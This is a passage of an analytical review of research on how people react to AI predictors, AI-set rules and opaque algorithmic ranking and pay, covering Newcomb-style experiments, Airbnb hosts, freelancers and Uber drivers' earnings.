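The task is a small version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. In the usual version, one box holds $1,000, the other holds $1 million or nothing, and the predictor has a good record. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that there is still no consensus on what to do.

People who reason causally take both boxes because their choice can't change how much money is in the box. People who reason evidentially treat their choice as a sign of what the predictor foresaw. If they take one box, the predictor probably expected that, so the box is probably full. Similarly, a student's nerves before an exam may be a sign that they haven't studied enough, even though calming down wouldn't make them better prepared.

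Neal argues for taking both boxes in any version that could happen with present technology. The exception would be a predictor so good that it had to simulate the person's thoughts, because the person deciding might then be the simulation, whose choice determines what goes in the box.

Evidential reasoning favours one box only if the predictor is accurate enough. If p is the chance that the prediction matches the choice, the average payoffs in dollars are:

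Box B alone: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

Both boxes: 1 × p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 − 3p

Taking only box B pays more on average when 3p is greater than 4 − 3p, so the predictor's accuracy, p, must exceed 2/3. In the million-dollar version, it must exceed only 50.05 per cent. Naito and Shirado made the uncertain prize much smaller so that they could pay people real money, which raised the accuracy needed.

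In the second experiment, before learning what was in Box B, participants estimated how often the AI would correctly predict the choice they had just made. The average estimate was 62.1 per cent for people who hadn't chatted with the AI and 62.9 per cent for those who had. If the AI is right 62 per cent of the time, taking Box B alone earns $1.86 on average and taking both boxes earns $2.14. Someone with a typical belief about the AI's accuracy should therefore have taken both boxes, even if they treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted.

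Some participants presumably thought the AI was right more than two-thirds of the time, and evidential reasoning could explain why they gave up the dollar. If it did, those who took Box B alone should have rated the AI as more accurate than those who took both, but the two groups' estimates did not clearly differ.

Naito and Shirado recognise that belief in the AI's accuracy doesn't fully explain the choice, and propose that people also differ in "internal coherence", the tendency to act as they anticipate acting. People with more of it see a closer link between what the AI predicted and what they will do, which might explain why two people with the same opinion of the AI chose differently. The threshold still applies, however, since the paper's mathematics requires an accuracy above 2/3 even for someone with perfect coherence. They also fitted a statistical model that mixes causal and evidential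 reasoning, which gave an 82.6 per cent probability that people relied more on evidential reasoning with the AI than with the random device. They acknowledge that this is not decisive.

Participants' comments suggest that they reasoned in different ways. One used evidential reasoning: they would normally have taken both boxes to be safe but, "assuming the AI is highly accurate", chose only Box B. Another thought the AI would expect them to be careful, "so I did the opposite." But if the AI had predicted that they would take both boxes, Box B was empty, and taking only that box would earn them nothing. Although participants had passed a comprehension check, some seem to have treated the task as a contest they could win by surprising the AI.

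Those who took Box B alone also tended to be more willing to take risks, perhaps because they saw the choice as one between a gamble on $3 and a safe $1. They scored higher on AI literacy too, so they are less likely to have given up the dollar because they knew little about AI.

Uncertainty itself may also incline people to take one box. Neal cites the psychologists Shafir and Tversky for this idea. In their 1992 experiment, 65 per cent of people took one box. Someone might take both boxes if told what was in Box B, whether it was full or empty, but take only one if they don't know. Uncertainty can't fully explain Naito and Shirado's results, though, because people with the random device didn't know what was in the box either, and far fewer of them gave up the dollar.

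### When predictions keep failing

In another of Naito and Shirado's experiments, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take Box B alone, and the share who did so stayed level. For the other half, it always predicted both boxes, and the share who took Box B alone fell from about half in the first round to 30.6 per cent in the last. That was still twice the 15.3 per cent in the earlier experiment's random groups. Naito and Shirado conclude that an AI's predictions can influence people even when they repeatedly see it fail.

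The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the AI always predicted both boxes and so was wrong only when a participant took Box B alone. Participants who took both boxes every time saw it get every prediction right. Only those who took Box B alone in all five rounds saw it fail every time, and they had seen only four failures when they made their last choice. The comparison group came from a different experiment and made only one choice, so playing repeatedly could explain part of the gap.

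Repetition also gives people a causal reason to give up the dollar. The researchers didn't tell participants that the AI's predictions were fixed, so someone might have taken Box B alone, hoping the AI would learn to expect this and fill the box next time. Treiman and colleagues' participants similarly gave up money by refusing unfair offers while training an AI. Neal says that a proper Newcomb problem excludes this motive, and that excluding it probably requires that nobody take part more than once.

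The AI's average accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent over the five rounds, although its predictions never changed. Accuracy rose because more people in the second group started taking both boxes, as the AI had predicted. This is a small case of performative prediction. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might think the AI was learning to predict the participants better.

### Human and AI predictors

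The experiments with real money compared an AI with a random device, so they can't show whether a human predictor would have had the same effect. To find out, Naito and Shirado asked 303 people to imagine three situations. Each person imagined one situation with an AI predictor, one with a human expert and one with no predictor.

In one situation, participants had interviewed at a company that makes offers only to candidates it predicts will not interview elsewhere. The company had already made its decision, but participants hadn't heard the result and had to choose whether to accept an interview at an equally attractive company. In the second, a freelancing platform had given priority for a well-paid task to people it predicted would apply for nothing else, and participants could also apply for a smaller task they were certain to get. In the third, a mobile provider had reserved a cheaper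 plan for customers it predicted would use little data, and participants were then offered free data. Turning down the interview, the smaller task or the free data is equivalent to giving up the dollar.

People did this in 10.6 per cent of cases when there was no predictor, 26.7 per cent when the predictor was an AI and 36.6 per cent when it was a human expert. Prediction had a clear effect, which was larger when the predictor was human.

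This doesn't necessarily mean people thought the human expert predicted better, because some objected to AI for other reasons. One "wouldn't want to work with a company" that used AI to guess whether candidates were looking elsewhere. That person had good reason to accept the other interview even if they thought the AI never made a mistake.

Some participants may also have doubted that the decision was final. One declined the second interview so as not to "jeopardize" an offer from the first company, as if the company could still change its decision. This caution would be sensible in real life, where companies do withdraw offers. A freelancer who turned down the smaller task for this reason would be trying to influence the platform's decision, whereas one who turned it down believing the decision was final would only be acting like the kind of person the platform rewards.

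People who see a prediction about themselves may react against it. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, trained a model on about 15,700 earlier decisions to predict how much of a £2 endowment a person would give to a stranger. In an experiment with 754 people, those who saw their predicted range gave less than those who saw no prediction, but they were not clearly more likely to go outside that range. The study tested for reactance, an urge to reassert one's freedom when it seems threatened, and participants prone to it did depart from their range by giving less.

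Reactance against the prediction can't fully explain the drop, because the drop was largest among people who never saw their prediction. They had learned that a human expert found the tool unhelpful and decided not to show them its prediction. The participants' earnings also didn't depend on what the AI predicted, so they could defy it without a financial penalty. A job candidate who thinks an offer depends on a prediction has more reason to go along with it.

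### Following rules and sharing turns

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether people follow an arbitrary rule as readily when it comes from ChatGPT as when it comes from a person. Each of 977 Americans saw 20 ten-cent coins disappear from a screen, one per second. They could press a button at any time to keep the coins that were left. The rule was not to press it until a minus sign turned into a plus. This took 12 seconds, so anyone who obeyed lost at least $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

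About half the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule. The others read that it came from another user of Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. The rule-following rate was 64.3 per cent when the rule came from ChatGPT and 63.9 per cent when it came from the human. Suri and colleagues had expected more compliance with the human's rule. The sample was large enough that a true difference of more than 6.7 percentage points is unlikely. The two groups also held similar beliefs about how many others would follow the rule and how acceptable it was to break it.

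Participants felt closer to other Prolific users than to ChatGPT, with average ratings of 5.7 and 3.9 on an 11-point scale. Closeness had no clear effect on whether they obeyed in the task itself. But when they said what they would do if various proportions of other people obeyed or disapproved of disobedience, each extra point of closeness to the rule's author went with about two percentage points more compliance, whether the author was human or not. Researchers can't randomly assign how close people feel to ChatGPT, so those who felt closer may have differed in other ways.

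The human who set the rule in this experiment was a stranger with no more authority than the participant, so the result doesn't show that people would obey an AI as readily as a boss. Neither the human nor the AI could reward or punish anyone. Participants may have been obeying the researchers, who presented the rule in both groups. Earlier experiments in which the researchers set such rules found similar rates of compliance. About a third of participants said they would follow the rule regardless of how many others disapproved of breaking it. The habit of following rules may have influenced them more than who set this one.

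Allocation gives the decision-maker more power, since people who aren't given a share can't get one by refusing to comply. In *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior* (Claure, Kim and colleagues, 2023), 116 pairs of strangers played a shared game of Tetris, in which players steer falling blocks into place. Only one player controlled each block. Participants thought that either another person or an AI chose who got the next block, but a program always made the choice. It gave the players in some pairs equal turns, and in other pairs it gave one player 90 per cent of the turns.

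Players who got few turns rated the distribution 2.81 out of 5 for fairness, compared with 3.66 for those with equal shares and 3.84 for those with most of the turns. They also felt more distant from the allocator and their partner than players with equal shares did, although the partner had no say in the allocation. An employer who lets software divide up the work could therefore damage relations among staff.

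Fairness ratings did not clearly depend on whether people thought a human or an AI was allocating the turns. For players who got few turns, the estimated difference was 0.06 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3. A small effect is still possible, but it would be much smaller than the effect of getting fewer turns.

Players who received most of the turns did seem to judge their partner's dominance differently depending on the allocator's identity, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. Its abstract says the partner seemed less dominant when an AI allocated the turns, while its introduction says more dominant. The result was also only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the allocator mattered. Everyone received the same $4, so an unfair allocation made the game less fun for players but didn't reduce their pay.

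### When an AI decides for the other player

People behaved differently when an AI made another person's decisions in games played for money. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five standard games in pairs. ChatGPT sometimes made one player's decisions, but that player still received the winnings.

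In the trust game, one player decides whether to rely on the other to return a fair share of the money. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by not cooperating, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. In the stag hunt, cooperating earns a player the most if the other also cooperates, and in the coordination game, both gain by choosing the same option. The fifth game was the ultimatum game, which Treiman and colleagues also used.

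| Behaviour | When a human decided for the other player | When ChatGPT decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other player | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Chose the commonest option in the coordination game | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |

The ultimatum game comes closest to outcome dependence, because the proposer gets nothing if the other player refuses the offer. People offered less to an AI than to a human, the opposite of what we would expect if they were especially anxious to please it. Participants said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other player, even though a low offer still left a real person with less money. They also considered AI less trustworthy and less cooperative than humans, which may explain why they were less willing to rely on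 it in the other games.

When participants couldn't tell whether they faced a human or ChatGPT, they behaved much like participants who knew they faced a human. They expected many of the other players to hand their decisions to the AI, and players did so about 41 per cent of the time. The difference in how people treated humans and ChatGPT may therefore depend on knowing that the other party is an AI. The design may also have contributed to it. Participants who were told which they faced made two decisions, one for a human and one for ChatGPT, while the others made only one, and deciding for both could have encouraged people to treat the two differently.

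The AI made a clear difference only in Dvorak and colleagues' money games, perhaps because those games required people to guess what the other party would do and decide how generous to be. In the coins task and the Tetris game, people could react to the rule or the share of turns without thinking much about where it came from.

Naito and Shirado's imagined situations also required a guess about the other party, and people gave up fewer opportunities because of an AI's predictions than because of a human expert's. In the coins task, people followed an AI's arbitrary rule about as often as a stranger's. Together, these results are evidence against the idea that AI has a special authority over people. An AI source seems to make people less trusting and less generous, but there is little sign that it makes them more deferential. The only direct comparison between human and AI predictors used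 imaginary jobs and tasks, so a better test would add a human predictor to the box task and make the prize large enough to matter.

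## Interviews with hosts and freelancers ranked by an opaque algorithm

The experiments with AI predictors and allocators were short, and few participants saw enough of the system to form a theory about it. Freelancers and Airbnb hosts may be ranked by the same algorithm for years, with much of their income depending on it. Interviewers can ask what they have come to believe about the algorithm and what they do as a result.

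### A score nobody could work out

For three years, Rahman studied freelancers who found clients through an online market for skilled work, where he had also registered as a user. His later book, *Inside the Invisible Cage* (2024), draws on 118 interviews, according to a review by Katalinić (2025).

When Rahman joined the platform, freelancers could see roughly where their scores came from. Gaskell explains in *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work* that clients rated each finished project, and that higher-value projects counted for more. But the scores were easy to game, and nearly everyone had close to five stars, so the scores did little to distinguish freelancers. The platform replaced these scores with ones from an algorithm whose criteria it kept secret, and far fewer freelancers got top marks.

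In an essay for Marxist Sociology, Rahman writes that when a project ended without any obvious problem, the freelancer's score might rise, fall or stay the same. One of the highest-rated freelancers compared this to getting a grade in a class without knowing the criteria, and asked, "how are you supposed to improve?" Some freelancers thought they had worked out the rule but couldn't confirm it, because the algorithm had changed or others had seen it behave differently. The platform offered no appeal. Rahman told an interviewer he was surprised that even the most successful and experienced freelancers understood the algorithm no better than others.

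The platform had reserved the right to do all this in its terms of service. Rahman explains on the blog The Page 99 Test (2024) that these terms let it control how feedback appeared without workers' consent or awareness. In Pettit's sense, the platform therefore had power over the freelancers even while it left the old score unchanged.

Software calculated the old score too, so the change was from an open rule to a hidden one, and it is weak evidence about how people respond to AI compared with human judgement. Many freelancers also lost their top scores at the same time, which could have worried them even if they had known the formula. But Rahman found that people whose scores hadn't changed were also "very much on edge", which suggests that the secrecy contributed to their worry.

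### Experimenting or holding back

Whether Rahman's freelancers experimented or cut back depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform and whether their score had recently dropped. According to Gaskell, highly rated freelancers who got much of their income from the platform tended to experiment if their scores had recently fallen, hoping to raise them, and otherwise tended to cut back to protect their scores.

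It makes sense for a freelancer with a good score to hold back, because any new project could lower it for no apparent reason. Once the score has fallen, the freelancer has less to protect and more reason to find out what went wrong.

Rahman's essay adds that freelancers who relied on the platform and had seen their scores fall tried to persuade clients to deal with them elsewhere, although the platform could suspend them for it. Those who didn't rely on it looked for other sources of gig work, but no other platform gave them the same access to clients. Gaskell treats moving clients off the platform as a way of restricting activity, which seems to put the same freelancers in both groups. They could have been testing ways to repair their scores while preparing for the possibility that nothing would work. Moving a client elsewhere is also closer to resistance than turning work down is, because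 the freelancer keeps the work and the platform loses the revenue.

These responses only partly fit the hidden-cutoff example. In that example, a person with more at stake never tries less hard, but Rahman's dependent freelancers did less when they had a good score to lose.

### Pleasing guests and the ranking

In 2018, Shagun Jhaver and two Airbnb researchers, Yoni Karpfen and Judd Antin, studied 15 Airbnb hosts. The abstract of *Understanding Double Negotiations in Algorithmic Evaluations* describes hosts as engaged in a "double negotiation", in which they have to attract guests and also appeal to algorithms they only partly understand. The study calls the worry this can cause "algorithmic anxiety".

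A *New Yorker* essay quoted in Belshaw's *Algorithmic Anxiety* reports that most of the 15 hosts worried about where their listings appeared in search results. Some logged in repeatedly during the day or kept updating their availability because they suspected that the algorithm favoured active hosts. Marketoonist (2022) mentions another tactic from the same research, marking a listing as "child safe" when it wasn't. Unlike frequent logins, this could harm guests, because a parent might rely on the false label.

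Fifteen hosts are too few to show how common any of this is, and the involvement of Airbnb's staff may have affected what the hosts said. A host might play down breaking the rules, or exaggerate their worries in the hope of getting the company to explain more.

Hosts also discuss the algorithm unprompted. Cheng and Foley (2019), in *Algorithmic management*, analysed 545 English-language posts that they found by searching Airbnb's host forum for the word "algorithm". They sorted the posts by theme, and some fitted more than one.

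| Theme | Posts |
|---|---|
| Confusion about the algorithm | 228 |
| Anxiety or frustration | 160 |
| Manipulation | 78 |
| Resistance | 74 |
| Airbnb's penalties and rewards | 63 |
| Experimentation | 54 |
| A sense of control | 33 |

Anxiety or frustration appeared in about 29 per cent of the posts, but the share of hosts who felt this way may be different. The forum contained nearly 700,000 posts, and hosts who never thought about the algorithm had no reason to mention it.

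Some of the manipulation in these posts was very mild. One host recommended small changes to a listing's wording so that the algorithm would "think you are staying active and engaged", and advised others never to cancel and to avoid declining requests. A host who follows this advice may accept guests they would rather refuse. Another host resolved to "(try to) stop worrying" about penalties and concentrate on doing a good job. Cheng and Foley count this as resistance, although Airbnb might not object to it.

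### How false theories survive

One host on the forum said their listing seemed to drop in the rankings after they used Airbnb's dispute resolution system, and their bookings were only just recovering. The host suspected that the algorithm ranks hosts lower for using the system, and said they would hesitate to use it again.

Cheng and Foley leave open whether the host was right. Bookings can also fall because the season has ended or a cheaper flat has opened nearby, and the host couldn't know how those months would have gone without the dispute. If the host now avoids disputes, they will never see one pass without harm, so they may keep the belief for years and give up money that a guest owes them. Other hosts who read the post may do the same without having had any trouble.

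Theories about what to do are easier to test, but the results can mislead. Suppose rewording a listing has no effect and a host's bookings are equally likely to rise or fall each week. If 1,000 hosts reword their listings every week for three weeks, about 125 will see their bookings rise all three times. Those hosts will have a convincing success story to post on a forum, while the others will have little to report. Cheng and Foley found that hosts whose strategies seemed to work kept using those strategies and felt more in control, while hosts whose strategies failed felt less in control and more anxious.

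People who experiment after a setback are especially easy to mislead. If a freelancer's score has dropped partly through bad luck, it will probably recover somewhat whatever they do, and they may credit the last thing they tried. The dependent, highly rated freelancers who experimented after a drop were in this position. Someone with a good score who takes on less work and keeps the score can also conclude that caution worked. The "superstitious reactivity" in Rahman's dissertation could persist in this way even among intelligent, attentive people.

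A company can't necessarily end a folk theory by denying it. The Daily Herald describes cable technicians who worried about a supposed glitch in customer ratings at Spectrum, an American cable company. The company replied that customer feedback didn't determine individual technicians' pay. The Daily Herald acknowledges that the glitch may exist only in the technicians' lore. But a technician who can't inspect the system has to decide whether to trust the company or a colleague who has no obvious reason to mislead them.

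Workers can respond differently when they know what earns points. *When a Bot Scores your Karma* (Lix and Valentine, 2020) is an 18-month study of a company that organised a network of over 800 freelance software developers into teams. Each freelancer had a public "karma" score, which the company used to decide who got work. An internal wiki listed the points team members earned for delivering on time and satisfying the client. Freelancers often considered the score coercive and flawed, and some resisted it. Yet they also became intensely engaged with it, helped one another and did extra work for the network.

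Lix and Valentine think the score seemed fair because it was consistent and its rules were written down, even though people didn't believe it measured quality accurately. Engagement dropped when the company replaced it with an evaluation system without an algorithm. This suggests that workers don't always prefer human evaluation, but the new system also had no public ranking, so the freelancers may have missed the competition more than the algorithm.

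### Shared knowledge and resistance

People who compare notes can learn things they couldn't discover alone, such as whether a sudden drop affected everyone or only them. But nobody on the Airbnb forum had the authority or information to turn conflicting stories into one reliable account. Cheng and Foley call this fragmented sensemaking, in which many people contribute explanations that nobody puts together.

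Food couriers in China face a similar problem, but with several controls at once. *How Do Workers Cope With An Opaque Algorithmic Control System?* (Hao, Hess and Tarafdar, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 workers and managers on a delivery platform there. Earlier research had mostly examined how workers interpret one control at a time, but platforms combine controls and keep changing them. A courier who gets fewer orders after a late delivery might blame the delay, a customer's complaint or a quiet evening. The preliminary analysis suggests that workers cope by building a mental model of "the system" as a whole. They disagree about whether it is fair.

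Workers also learn where the system doesn't monitor them. Cameron and Rahman's *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* compared a ride-hailing company with a freelance platform, using 107 interviews with 63 drivers and interviews with 59 freelancers and 18 clients. On both platforms, customers rated workers, and an algorithm used the ratings to determine what work each worker could get. Cameron and Rahman found that workers had the most room to resist before a job began, when the customer couldn't yet rate them.

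Drivers phoned passengers, supposedly to check their names, and used the call to find out the destination. Many cancelled if the passenger was rude, because they expected a bad rating. One driver said that passengers who wanted to change the pickup point had to "pass the attitude test". Cancelling also counted against drivers, but they preferred that penalty to the risk of a bad rating.

Freelancers negotiated more openly. One told clients that he required "a promise of 5 stars and a nice review" before starting work. Another offered a low price in return for a guaranteed perfect rating. Kellogg Insight reports that some asked clients to split one project into several contracts so that each would produce its own rating. If a job was going badly, a freelancer might cancel it and lose the pay to avoid a low score. The platform allowed ratings only after the work was done, but freelancers believed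 it wasn't really checking their messages.

Most of these tactics are gaming, because they raise the score without improving the work. They can still cost workers money. In interviews discussed in the *Journal of Management Studies*, crowdworkers described accepting lower pay in exchange for good reviews. According to the University of Bristol's *New international research reveals majority of gig economy workers feel under threat*, some remote workers worked unpaid hours or did whole jobs for free to avoid bad ratings.

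The same person can comply with the algorithm and resist it on the same day. A driver might offer one passenger chilled water in the hope of five stars, then cancel on the next because that passenger sent a curt message. A researcher who observed only completed rides would see good service and might conclude that the ratings had made drivers obedient.

Whether people resist also depends on their resources. In the University of Göttingen's *When the algorithm becomes the boss*, the business professor Martin Adam describes research on how platform workers contest algorithmic control. They may try to understand the algorithm, find alternatives such as work on other platforms, or make themselves heard, for example by keeping records and joining networks. These resources can help them exploit loopholes, rely less on one platform or challenge it openly. Adam warns that workers who don't resist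 haven't necessarily consented, since they may lack the means to resist.

The platform can close a loophole after noticing it, and workers then look for another. Adam thinks open confrontation can have more lasting effects if it changes institutions or regulations. The researchers worked with Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' organisation, so they may have heard more from people who already had allies than they would have by studying isolated drivers.

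Sometimes workers can't fix a low score by changing their behaviour. In *The Platform-Enabled Durability of Colonial Racial Capitalism*, Medvedeva (2025) studied Black Airbnb hosts in two majority-Black wards of Washington DC. Guests who felt "unsafe" in these neighbourhoods for racist reasons gave the hosts low ratings for location, which the hosts couldn't raise by cleaning better or answering messages faster. These ratings lowered the hosts' overall scores, made their listings less visible and reduced their bookings.

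### What people can report about themselves

Interviews are most useful for learning people's motives. A database can show that a host marked a flat as child safe, but not that the host did it to rise in the rankings. A host has little to gain by inventing that motive, so admitting to it is more believable than claiming to always put guests first. For the freelance platform, Cameron and Rahman could also read messages from 200 projects, which showed how freelancers dealt with clients when they weren't talking to a researcher.

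Anxiety is harder to trace to a cause. People know they are worried, but a host with a large mortgage might worry about bookings even if the ranking formula were published. Rice University's *Hidden costs of gig work* reports research in which gig workers who received negative ratings found it harder to recover mentally and perform well the next day. This supports what interviewees say about the emotional effect of ratings, but a bad rating could have that effect whether or not the worker knows how an algorithm will use it.

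Interviews held long after a new algorithm arrives may miss freelancers who left soon after the change. Those who remain are probably more likely to be people who can't easily leave, so interviews may make users seem more trapped than they were on average, and miss the anger of those who quit. People who stay can also get used to their situation. Rahman, Weiss and Karunakaran (2023), in *The Experimental Hand*, studied a platform that kept experimenting with how it worked. Workers first gained autonomy and then lost it, and eventually they treated the loss as "business as usual". A researcher who interviewed them only at the end might think they were content when they were resigned to the change.

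None of these studies included a matched group of workers under a human boss, but one driver in Cameron and Rahman's study made the comparison himself. In a restaurant, he said, you can talk to an unhappy customer, apologise or ask for help, "But here, nothing—it's a computer, a machine." He was complaining about having nobody to talk to, and a company could cause the same frustration with human staff who read from a script. The ratings came from passengers, and another driver pointed out that two passengers on the same shared ride could rate it differently because one was in a bad mood. Drivers would have the same reason to fear that passenger if a human manager read the ratings and decided whom to dismiss.

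## Planning work and income under algorithmic pay

A ranking algorithm affects people's income indirectly, by sending them more or fewer clients or guests, whereas dynamic pay affects it directly. Under Uber's old UK rates, which Vladimir could put into a spreadsheet, drivers received the fare minus a fixed commission and could work out in advance what an airport run would pay. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and had extended it across the UK by that summer. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) explains that the passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently. Both depend on the place, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

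According to Kala's *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2026), drivers on Uber's old American rates could see roughly how far away a passenger was before accepting a trip, but not the destination or the fare. Now they see the pay before accepting, which makes each offer easier to judge, but they can no longer calculate what later offers will be worth. They have to guess, and the guess affects when they work, where they wait, whether they turn down one job in the hope of a better one, and how much rent they can commit to.

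### Lower, more variable and less predictable pay

Suppose a driver earns £120 a day, five days a week. If pay falls to £100 a day, the driver can still plan, but has to work more, spend less or find another job.

If pay becomes more variable, a driver who earns £600 a week might make £80 a day from Monday to Thursday and £280 every Friday. A driver who knows this pattern can save some of Friday's money and take Tuesday off. If pay also becomes unpredictable, the £280 day might fall on any day of the week. The weekly total is the same, but the driver no longer knows which day to take off. If the number of good days also changes from week to week, the total changes too, and the driver can't budget either.

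Any of these changes could lead a driver to work longer hours, whether to make up lost income, save for a bad week or avoid missing a good day, so longer hours alone don't show which change the driver is responding to.

### Pay before and after the change

Binns and colleagues studied Uber's records of over 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had used their rights under data protection law to get the records from Uber through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

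Drivers' hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. An employment tribunal counted all the time a driver is logged in and available. On that definition, average hourly pay fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, allowing for inflation but not for drivers' costs. Uber counts only the time spent carrying passengers or driving to collect them, and on its definition pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91.

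The two definitions differ by waiting time, which Uber doesn't pay for. Judging very roughly from the averages, the paid share of drivers' time fell from 60 to 53 per cent. If that share had stayed at 60 per cent, pay on the tribunal's definition would have fallen by about 70p an hour instead of £3.14. In most months since 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

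Of the 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before the change to a year after, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts beforehand. Binns and colleagues found no clear difference in their hours or experience, so a driver who saw a colleague doing well under the new system would have had little way of knowing what to copy.

### Testing whether drivers could still predict pay

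To measure how predictable pay was, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to estimate a trip's pay from over 60 details, including its distance, duration, day and time. They tested whether models trained on one year's trips could predict pay for trips in another year. A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, 0 means they were no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means they were worse than that.

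| Year of the trips predicted | Model trained on the same year | Model trained on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.821 | 0.801 |
| 2022 | 0.861 | 0.837 |
| 2023 | 0.858 | −54.023 |
| 2024 | 0.891 | 0.886 |

The model trained on 2022 trips failed completely at predicting pay in 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that the knowledge drivers had built up over years may no longer help them. But the scores for models trained and tested on the same year hardly changed, so pay had not become random. By 2024, the previous year's trips predicted pay well again. Binns and colleagues accept that drivers may gradually relearn how pay works if Uber leaves the system unchanged.

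The old knowledge may also have kept some of its value. A score of −54 means squared errors about 55 times as large as those from guessing the average, and an experienced driver would probably not do that badly. Some models still predicted well years later. One trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.787 on trips from 2023, and one trained on trips from 2019 scored 0.833 on trips from 2024. Some of the collapse in scores may therefore come from the statistical method, or from Uber's record-keeping, which changed in February 2022.

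Another limit of the test as a measure of planning is that it gives the model each trip's distance and duration, which a driver planning the week ahead doesn't know. Weekly income also depends on how many jobs come up and how long the driver waits between them, so a driver could learn to predict the pay for a given trip accurately and still be unable to predict the week's income.

### Uber's reply and the limits of the records

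Uber said it did not "recognise the figures" and called some of the claims "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It pointed out that drivers see their potential earnings before accepting a trip, and that UK drivers had taken home more than £1 billion between January and March. That total doesn't contradict the study, because it depends on the number of drivers and the hours they work. Uber also said its average share of fares had been stable for several years. The drivers' records partly support this. The mean share stayed at 25 per cent, but the median rose to 29 per cent, and Uber kept a larger share of the more expensive fares.

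The 258 drivers volunteered from among about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and those who already had problems with Uber may have been more likely to sign up. The BBC reports that Worker Info Exchange commissioned the study, while Binns and colleagues describe the organisation as a partner.

The researchers also had no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old rates, so they can't say how much of the change dynamic pricing caused. This matters most for waiting time, which seems to account for most of the fall in hourly pay. One driver at a workshop they held spoke of "10,000 new drivers on the road". If that many had joined, waits could have lengthened even under the old rates.

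### How drivers changed their plans

Pay records show what drivers earned but not what they had planned. The eleven accounts Sharp published for the Trades Union Congress (TUC) provide more evidence about plans, though the TUC campaigns against dynamic pay. Worker Info Exchange, its international foundation and researchers at Nottingham Trent University supplied the interview material. Worker Info Exchange also helped to produce the pay study, so the accounts are not fully independent of it.

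Several drivers say they work longer hours because their pay has fallen. Khurram's working day went from ten hours to twelve, and he sleeps at least two hours less, because he needs the extra time "to make money". Mohammed, who drives in Lincoln, says he now works 12 to 14 hours to earn what he used to earn in six or seven. He also stays out because he can't tell when a good job will appear. He keeps telling himself "one more hour" in case prices surge, and checks the app when he is at home. He compares this to gambling with his time.

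Mohammed has also changed where he waits. He believes drivers close to a passenger get low offers, so he stays ten or twenty minutes away. He says this can turn a £3.90 job into a £7 one, but it means driving two or three times as far. The app may just be paying him for the longer drive to the passenger, in which case he is doing more work for the extra money.

Drivers need a rule they can apply within seconds to decide which jobs to accept. Kola, who has driven for Uber in London for more than eight years, looks for about £2 a mile. He has seen the same five miles pay £7 one time and £11 another, and he turns down £4. Such calculations seem common in delivery work too. Dobrzykowski, Tang and Masorgo (2026), in *A smarter way to match gig workers with consumers*, analysed 2 million delivery tasks and concluded that drivers carry out a "mental audit" of each one before accepting it.

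Kola can use his rule to judge whether an offer is good, but not to predict whether a better one is coming. He also worries that he will be offered fewer jobs if he refuses some. A driver at Binns and colleagues' workshop described having the same thought during a quiet spell: "is it because I just rejected two just now?" A driver who thinks this way may accept the next job whatever it pays.

Budgeting is even harder. Mohammed says his income for the same hours can vary by hundreds of pounds from week to week. He has reached his credit card limit and pays for tyres in instalments. Low pay alone could have put him in debt, but a driver who knew a bad week was coming could at least have saved for it or put off a purchase.

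Some drivers have stopped aiming for a particular sum. "You can't set a target," says Kola, who works 12 hours and hopes for the best. Mehmet says he is "leaving it to fate". Sharp attributes Mehmet's inability to plan a week's income more to volatility than to lower pay. But Mehmet also had a heart attack six months before the interview, after a slow day on which he had been worrying about his daily target. He says he would probably still feel that stress if he hadn't had the heart attack. He also suspects that Uber caps his earnings, which would make a higher target pointless. Volatility, the heart attack or the suspected cap could each explain why he gave up his target.

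Claude, a food courier in the Midlands, still aims for £100 a day because that is what he needs to live on. He can use this target without forecasting his pay, because he simply stops when he reaches it, but it makes him work longest when pay is worst. Suppose a courier earns £15 an hour one day and £10 the next. To make £100 each day, they work 6 hours 40 minutes and then 10 hours. If they split the same hours evenly between the two days, they would earn about £8 more in total but only £83 on the second day, which may not be enough if they have a bill due that evening.

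Of the three changes in pay, lower pay has the clearest link to a change in plans in these accounts. Khurram, Mohammed and Vladimir all say they work longer to make up for it. The pay records are consistent with this, as drivers were online for longer overall because waiting time rose while time spent on trips and driving to passengers stayed level. The evidence that unpredictable pay makes people abandon targets comes from only a few drivers.

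Drivers have learned to predict some of the variation in pay, and those who are free to choose their hours plan around it. Mehmet now works mainly in the early morning and early evening because, he says, he makes no money unless he works when the market demands it. Maryan, a single mother who drives in London, says that 6.30 to 11 a.m. pays best, but the school run keeps her from starting that early. Zara avoids night shifts, when surge prices are often highest, because she would feel unsafe.

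### Fitting a schedule to a published rule

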